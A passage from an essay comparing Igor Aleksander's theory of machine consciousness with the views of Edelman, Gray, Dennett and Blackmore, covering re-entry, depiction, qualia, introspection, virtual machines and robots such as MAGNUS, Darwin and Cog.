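Aleksander also used the term in his own work. He wrote in the 2004 slides that cells forming closed loops, or layers "re-entering", sustain depictive firing, and he used re-entry again to explain how a plan unfolds in imagination. He gave no source for the term, so his use of it is not evidence that he borrowed the idea from Edelman.

Aleksander's re-entrant loops preserve an image after its source has gone, whereas Edelman's reentry is needed even while the object is in view, as Darwin VIII's difficulties without it showed. Aleksander relied on locking, rather than re-entry, to hold a perceived scene together, since a colour and a shape could be linked by their shared location.

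The two ideas are closer on imagination. Edelman said in 2004 that he used the same circuits to see things and to picture them with his eyes closed. *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience* (McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues, 2016), a later study from his group, describes a humanoid robot called Darwin XIII. The robot saw an object for one second and, after a one-second gap, saw either the same object, possibly rotated, or a different one. It had to make a particular movement if the objects matched. Its network learned sequences of views to do this, much as Aleksander's networks learned sequences of states they could replay.

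Crick doubted that reentry could pick out conscious activity. In *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994), he wrote that "it is difficult to find a pathway that is not reentrant" (quoted in Fehlinger, 2000, *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*). If nearly every pathway in the brain loops back on itself, loops cannot be what separates conscious from unconscious processing. Aleksander and Edelman therefore both need to say which loops matter. Edelman gave the more specific answer, pointing to the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, which passes on signals from most of the senses.

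In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett wrote that nobody would know what Edelman's circuits could do until someone built them into a complete cognitive architecture, comparable to ACT* and Soar, AI systems that model human problem-solving with large sets of if-then rules. He called Edelman's attempt to cover everything from anatomy to philosophy "an instructive failure" and thought Edelman had dismissed potential allies too quickly. Horgan reported that Dennett also said, in a later review, that reentry was simply feedback. Darwin VIII, a robot that picks out a preferred shape, went some way towards meeting Dennett's demand for a working model, but it is still far from a complete architecture.

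### Gray's review

Gray believed in the hard problem and doubted that correlations alone could solve it. He thought solving it would take a conceptual revolution, probably forced by accumulating experiments, as new data had forced physicists beyond Newton. He reviewed Max Velmans's *Understanding Consciousness* and recommended that new readers start there, but he thought Velmans's proposal, that first-person and third-person accounts are both correct and complement each other, only restated the problem.

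Gray thought Edelman and Tononi were the most likely forerunners of a real theory. They took general properties of consciousness, such as its unity and limited capacity, and looked for matching properties in the brain. Gray admired this but denied that it was an explanation. He complained about a diagram that had a box labelled "primary consciousness" among boxes labelled with brain regions. It reminded him of the cartoon in which a line of Einstein's equations reads "And then there is a miracle!" Their claim that the wiring of the cortex and thalamus can sustain consciousness, while that of other regions cannot, impressed him most because experiments could test it.

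Gray found *How to Build a Mind* entertaining, narrower and less demanding. In one of its invented scenes, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield says that "messing about with computers gets you nowhere". Gray pointed out that the real Greenfield accepted the value of computer models, and that Aleksander accepted the value of neuroscience. He worried that the book made everything seem easy. In the passages he quoted, Aleksander assumed that a conscious system must be able to create "ego-centred representations", and found it evident that when neurons fire in a way that reflects the world's cohesiveness, "one says" that the organism feels, perceives or imagines the world. Gray replied that this was far from evident, and that philosophers had argued at length against identifying firing neurons with sensations.

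Gray's criticism is fair. Taken literally, Aleksander's sentence is about what people say of an organism, which is a weaker claim than the one Gray attacked, but elsewhere Aleksander identified the mind with a state structure. Gray's complaint about matching properties also applies to Aleksander, since pairing an axiom with a mechanism does not explain why the mechanism should produce the experience.

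### Does the brain contain representations?

Gray's other objection was that Aleksander relied on representations at all. Gray noted that Edelman and Tononi had argued, from how the brain works, against the idea that it contains any. Edelman's earlier book gives the main reasons. A code needs fixed meanings, but no one assigns meanings to a brain's signals in advance. Edelman also thought that the brain categorises afresh each time it remembers, and may use different groups of neurons each time, rather than retrieving coded descriptions from a store.

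Depiction is a good answer to the point about fixed meanings. Because eye movements tie each neuron's firing to a place, the brain needs no codebook. In 2004 Aleksander linked depiction to the philosopher Alva Noë's account of perception as something an organism does by moving and sensing. Edelman had a very similar view, that an animal's movements drive its perceptual categories. If "representation" means only firing that guides action towards things in the world, Edelman had little reason to deny that brains contain it.

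The point about memory is harder for Aleksander to answer. After iconic learning, a network remembers by returning to the state it learned or one close to it, which is much nearer to a stored picture than Edelman would accept. Recordings from an animal that repeatedly remembers the same place could help decide between them. Nearly the same pattern of neural activity each time would favour Aleksander, while patterns that varied widely as the animal behaved the same way would favour Edelman. Aleksander could still count the varied patterns as one state at a coarser level, but he would then need a rule for deciding when two patterns are the same state.

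Gray added his own reason, based on Velmans's view that the brain constructs the whole experienced world. He accepted that view and concluded that experiences have nothing outside to represent except the world as physics describes it. That exception covers much of what Aleksander needs, because depiction mainly represents position, and a lamp's position is part of the physical world. The argument has more force against the felt redness of a red lamp, which depiction does little to explain.

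### Edelman's conscious artefact

Edelman insisted that the brain is not a computer and runs no software. He also wrote in 1992 that building artefacts might be the only way to integrate what scientists know about the brain. Clancey thought Edelman's refusal to call his own simulations computers was "silly", since a supercomputer ran NOMAD. Edelman's position makes more sense as an objection to fixed programs. A computer can simulate a nervous system that forms categories from its own encounters with the world, without anyone writing them into the program.

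In the 2004 interview, Edelman said that machines might one day be conscious but would not be like us, because they would lack our bodies and our evolved circuits. He later went further. In *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, Krichmar (2021) recalls a meeting at Edelman's institute, probably soon after the April 2006 AISB convention in Bristol. After Krichmar reported on the state of machine consciousness, Edelman said, "I think the time has come to build a conscious artifact." Krichmar writes that Edelman had not wanted to build one until then. His account relies on a page of notes and a memory some fifteen years old.

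Edelman listed ten steps. His group had made some progress on the first four, which were reentrant architecture, a model of the thalamus and cortex, value systems and a suitable body. The next five were motor control, learning that carries over to new tasks, communication, thought and language. The last was "kindergarten", a period of teaching, which he included because he thought consciousness depends on an individual's history.

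Several of these overlap with Aleksander's axioms, particularly thought with imagination and value with emotion. The two differ most on the body. Edelman wanted soft, flexible materials and a sense of the body's position, which he expected to give the machine a sense of self. He told the meeting that "any sensor will do, but need haptics", meaning touch. Aleksander's best-known demonstrations are visual, and MAGNUS imagined its banana without a body. Edelman's group later worked on the project, but Krichmar judged in 2021 that nobody had yet combined all ten steps in one system.

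## How close was he to Dennett?

Dennett worked on a robot too, and it led to the only recorded exchange between him and Aleksander. By 1994 he was on a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designing Cog, a life-size humanoid with arms, moving eyes and no legs. *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett, 1994) described the plan, and the Royal Society printed the discussion that followed. Aleksander asked whether anyone really needed to tackle embodiment to study consciousness. Dennett answered that a real body has inaccurate sensors and motors that drift, and that software that could cope with them should be useful for other tasks. In the paper he called this a hunch about engineering and denied that a body adds any "special vital juice".

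By 2009 Aleksander had his own reason to value robots. He thought a system that existed only in simulation could be conscious only of other things inside the computer. Neither he nor Dennett mentioned Aleksander's theory in the exchange, and there is no record of Dennett writing about it elsewhere. Aleksander did comment on Dennett, in 2007 and 2009. The rest of the comparison relies on what each man published separately and excludes the lines Aleksander invented for "Dennett" in *How to Build a Mind*.

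### Multiple drafts

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett attacked what he called the Cartesian Theatre, the idea that the brain's results come together in one place, where an inner audience watches them. For Descartes, that audience was an immaterial soul. Dennett thought that many scientists had dropped the soul but kept the theatre. In his own multiple drafts model, many processes interpret sensory input at once and revise one another's results, like drafts of an article circulating among editors, with no final version. In his statement for the supplement that Robinson introduced, he wrote that conscious events are the ones that win a competition with other events and so have a more lasting influence on what happens next.

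One of Dennett's main examples was an illusion in which a red spot flashes on a screen and, a moment later, a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. But the brain has no information about the green spot until it appears. Perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has added the change of colour, or perhaps the person experiences two separate spots and the brain then alters the memory. Dennett argued that there is no fact about which of these happened, because both explanations assume an exact moment at which something enters consciousness.

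He took the same position on qualia. In the 1996 statement he wrote that the work of consciousness, including appreciation and emotional reaction, is spread over many networks throughout the body. Once science has accounted for all these tasks, he argued, no qualia remain to be explained, and the hard problem is "an artefact of false accounting".

Searle replied by asking readers to pinch their forearms. The pinch sends signals to the brain, the reader feels it, and the reader is then disposed to say "I felt a pinch". Searle accused Dennett of denying the feeling, which is what a theory should explain, and compared the result to *Hamlet* without the prince. According to Searle, Dennett answered that there only seems to be such a feeling. That is hard to accept for pain, because seeming to be in pain is already unpleasant.

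### An eliminativist who kept qualia

In his essay for the same supplement, Aleksander wrote that some philosophers "may accurately call me an eliminativist". An eliminativist about something holds that it does not exist and that a good theory will do without it. He wrote this after making his comparison with phlogiston and before challenging critics to show that mechanisms fall short.

Dennett had shifted the burden of proof in much the same way. Cog's designers meant to give it preferences and make it responsible for its own welfare. If someone objected that its pleasures and pains were only imitations, Dennett asked on what grounds. He granted that they might be crude, but said that those of a clam or a housefly might be too.

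The label fits Aleksander less well when it comes to qualia, because according to the same essay a neural network can represent them. In 1996 he compared the extra ingredient that his critics thought he had left out to phlogiston, which chemists stopped believing in once they had explained burning. In *The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World* (2005), he held that mechanism and sensation are as inseparable as H2O and water, according to a review by the psychologist Susan Blackmore. Chemists still believed in water after finding that it is H2O, and Aleksander likewise tried to explain qualia while rejecting the extra ingredient.

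Some of the difference between Aleksander and Dennett comes from how they define terms. Closer to Truth's *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Model* describes Dennett as rejecting "intrinsic qualia", meaning felt qualities that a state has in itself, regardless of what it does. Aleksander's redness would be a network state with causes and effects, so he had little need for intrinsic qualia either. However, showing that a network can represent redness does not show that it feels anything, since an image file also represents redness.

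Aleksander was also less willing than Dennett to judge consciousness by function alone. In his 2014 Robohub article, he discussed IDA, a program that replaced the human advisers who assigned jobs to US Navy sailors. Its defenders argued that it was conscious because it had the cognitive processes that a human needs to be conscious. Aleksander doubted that having such processes is necessarily the same as experiencing consciousness as humans do. Dennett could have agreed that IDA had too few of them, but in his view, if a machine had them all, there would be no further question about whether it was conscious.

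The 2004 slides support the same conclusion. In them Aleksander noted "echoes" in his axioms of Chalmers's idea of structural coherence, which holds that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information the brain uses to guide behaviour. He hoped to find designs that can "cohere with sensation". That treats sensation as something a design has to match, and Dennett thought the false accounting began with such talk.

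### Reports and introspection

Dennett told Kam Patel, who interviewed him for the supplement, that researchers should let people say what it is like to be them and treat everything they say as data, but not assume it is true, since people can be wrong about their own subjective world. He called this method heterophenomenology. With the coloured spots, the datum is that people say the spot changed colour on the way, and the theory has to explain why they say it. Dennett added that researchers using this method had predicted and produced new kinds of experience, so the "ineffable residue" supposedly beyond their reach was "shrinking fast".

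Aleksander used his axioms to turn his own introspection into design requirements. This is risky if the introspection is mistaken. Suppose people believe they have a detailed inner picture of the whole room, when they really have a few details and the ability to look again. Dennett would try to explain why they believe this, whereas a designer who trusted the belief would build a machine with an inner picture that people do not have.

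By 2014 Aleksander's wording had come closer to Dennett's. He said he started from what he meant by calling himself conscious, then asked what a machine with language would need to "report similar internal sensations". Dennett could have accepted that as a research question. But Aleksander wanted the machine's inner states to resemble the sensations it reported. In 2009 he described checking this by displaying the states on a screen and comparing them with his own introspection.

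Dennett expected to learn less from screens. Cog had a bank of monitors that could show the activity of any of its 64 processors, which he compared to having electrodes permanently implanted in every neuron. But he predicted that the data would at first be almost as hard to interpret as brain scans, and that Cog would redesign itself until its makers no longer knew what it was doing. If it learned to hold a conversation, he thought, its own statements might rival the monitors as a way to know what it was doing and feeling. In the discussion he imagined a Cog built to say "it's green" when in a state called alpha. After some learning, it says so only in a state that is roughly like alpha, and the designers can no longer be sure that the words mean what they did.

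A month after that paper, Aleksander claimed in Times Higher Education to know what it was like to be Magnus. The pictures on his screen were certainly easier to read than Cog's data. But a picture of a banana doesn't show whether the machine treats the banana as food, as a memory or as a pattern with no importance. To find that out, an observer has to follow what the machine's state leads to.

### The virtual machine

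In *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, Aleksander (2007) explained virtual machines using the example of a calculator on a computer screen. The computer's electronics are nothing like those of a pocket calculator, but the same description of how they calculate applies to both. He credited Dennett with seeing that this makes mental states less closely tied to brain tissue. A mental state could belong to a virtual machine running on the brain, and many different physical systems could run the same virtual machine.

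In 2009 Aleksander quoted Dennett's description of consciousness as a "Von Neumannesque" virtual machine running on the parallel architecture of the brain. The standard computer design, named after John von Neumann, has a processor that carries out stored instructions one after another. Dennett thought that the brain does many things at once, while the stream of consciousness seems to deal with one thing at a time, as such a computer does. Aleksander kept the idea of a virtual machine but wrote that the reference to von Neumann "appears unnecessary". He did not explain why in detail, but one possible reason is that his own neural state machines already move from one state to the next, so they produce a sequence without a list of instructions or a central processor.

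Aleksander also set stricter requirements for the states themselves. The philosopher Ned Block had pointed out that a purely functional account needs only a state called "pain" that makes the organism likely to say "ouch", with no restriction on how the state is coded. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley, who work on the theory of virtual machines, replied that a real mental state involves several machines running at once. Someone with a headache may also be thinking about phoning a doctor, cooking a meal and paying the bills. Aleksander agreed, but added that the states must represent the world directly, and in fine enough detail to capture the smallest change in the world that the system is to be conscious of.

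The network in Aleksander's crow simulation, for instance, had a picture of 144 by 144 points. To be conscious of a single dot moving by one point, it needs a different state for each of the 20,736 places the dot could be. A label such as "dot on the left" would miss most of the movements. He concluded that anyone who takes such states seriously needs neural networks, and that researchers who use conventional AI methods must at least explain in what sense their models contain a world.

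This is a good argument for detailed representations but a weaker one for using neurons to hold them. Two numbers, one for the row and one for the column, would also distinguish all 20,736 positions, and an ordinary image file can store any picture of that size. Aleksander could answer that a stored file does nothing by itself, whereas a network's state helps to produce the next state. But a conventional program can also use a picture to produce its next state, and his own networks ran as simulations on conventional computers. Neural networks still have the practical advantage he gave in 1996, which is that they learn and generalise, so no programmer has to foresee every case.

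### Does depiction bring back the theatre?

Aleksander's theory includes an inner picture of an "out there" world, and in 1994 he described the screen of MAGNUS as showing the events that "come into its 'consciousness'". A follower of Dennett could object that this sounds like a theatre. This objection to Aleksander does not appear in any source, so the objection and the replies here are reconstructions from the two men's published views.

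Aleksander has a good answer to the objection that someone must be watching the picture. The screen is there for the experimenter, and unplugging it would change nothing in the network. The network's state helps determine its next state and the machine's actions. When the depiction of a cup on the right leads the arm to reach right, nothing inside the machine has to look at the depiction first.

But a theory can drop the inner observer and still hold that conscious events occur in a special medium. In his 1996 statement, Dennett denied that they occur in "any privileged medium in the brain", and depiction looks very like one. In 2007 Aleksander wrote that some parts of a mental state have a phenomenal character because they are the states of fine-grained networks that depict the world. For Dennett, a content is conscious because of how much influence it gains, whatever its format.

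In the case of the coloured spots, an experimenter could record every state of a simulated network and see whether it depicted a spot turning green on the way, or depicted two separate spots and then altered its memory. If the experience is the depiction, there is a fact about which of these the machine experienced. Dennett denied that there is such a fact. Aleksander could move towards Dennett by saying that a mental state is spread over several machines with no shared clock, but then the single picture on the screen would be a simplification. It would be better for him to accept that there is a fact, because a definite order of inner states requires no inner viewer, and Dennett's argument that brains lack such an order may not apply to a machine whose every step is recorded. He would still have to explain why these states, and not others in the same machine, are the experience.

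Blackmore (2005), in *Last great mystery is in the grey cells*, pressed him on this, though without mentioning the theatre. She complained that Aleksander never explains what it means for neural activity and sensation to be identical, or why the contents of depictions become experiences when the contents of other representations do not. She placed him in the "nothing extra" camp, but noticed that he still lapsed into saying that the brain "generates" or "supports" consciousness, as if it were something added. The 2004 slides contain similar wording, in a question about which mechanisms could "support the inner sensations". The wording would matter little if the identity were well established. Chemists accept that water is H2O because this explains so much about how water behaves, but depiction does not yet explain as much about qualia.

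Blackmore was not a neutral judge, since she argues that consciousness is an illusion, and in Blackmore (2024) she credits *Consciousness Explained* with marking the start of consciousness studies as a field. Aleksander rejected the illusion view, and she thought he got into a "fearful muddle" in doing so. In her view, he had confused ordinary visual illusions, which are mistakes about the world, with the "Grand Illusion", which is a mistake about experience itself. On that theory, people believe they have a rich and detailed view when they have only "fleeting scraps of perception".

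If she is right about the scraps, a machine with a detailed inner picture is a poor model of human vision. VisAw, Aleksander's later system for looking at faces, suggests a partial answer. On its display, the parts of a face that the artificial fovea is looking at are bright, and the parts it is imagining are darker. The eye takes in only a little at a time, and memory supplies the rest. But VisAw still builds up the whole face, and Grand Illusion theorists doubt that people do. In experiments they can cite, viewers miss large changes to a picture if the change happens during an eye movement or a brief flicker. These experiments do not refute Aleksander, because the brain might have held a detailed picture and failed to compare it with the new one. He could also accept a less detailed picture, because his 2009 rule requires only as much detail as the changes the system is to be conscious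 of. If people are conscious of fewer changes than they think, the rule requires a coarser picture than introspection would suggest.
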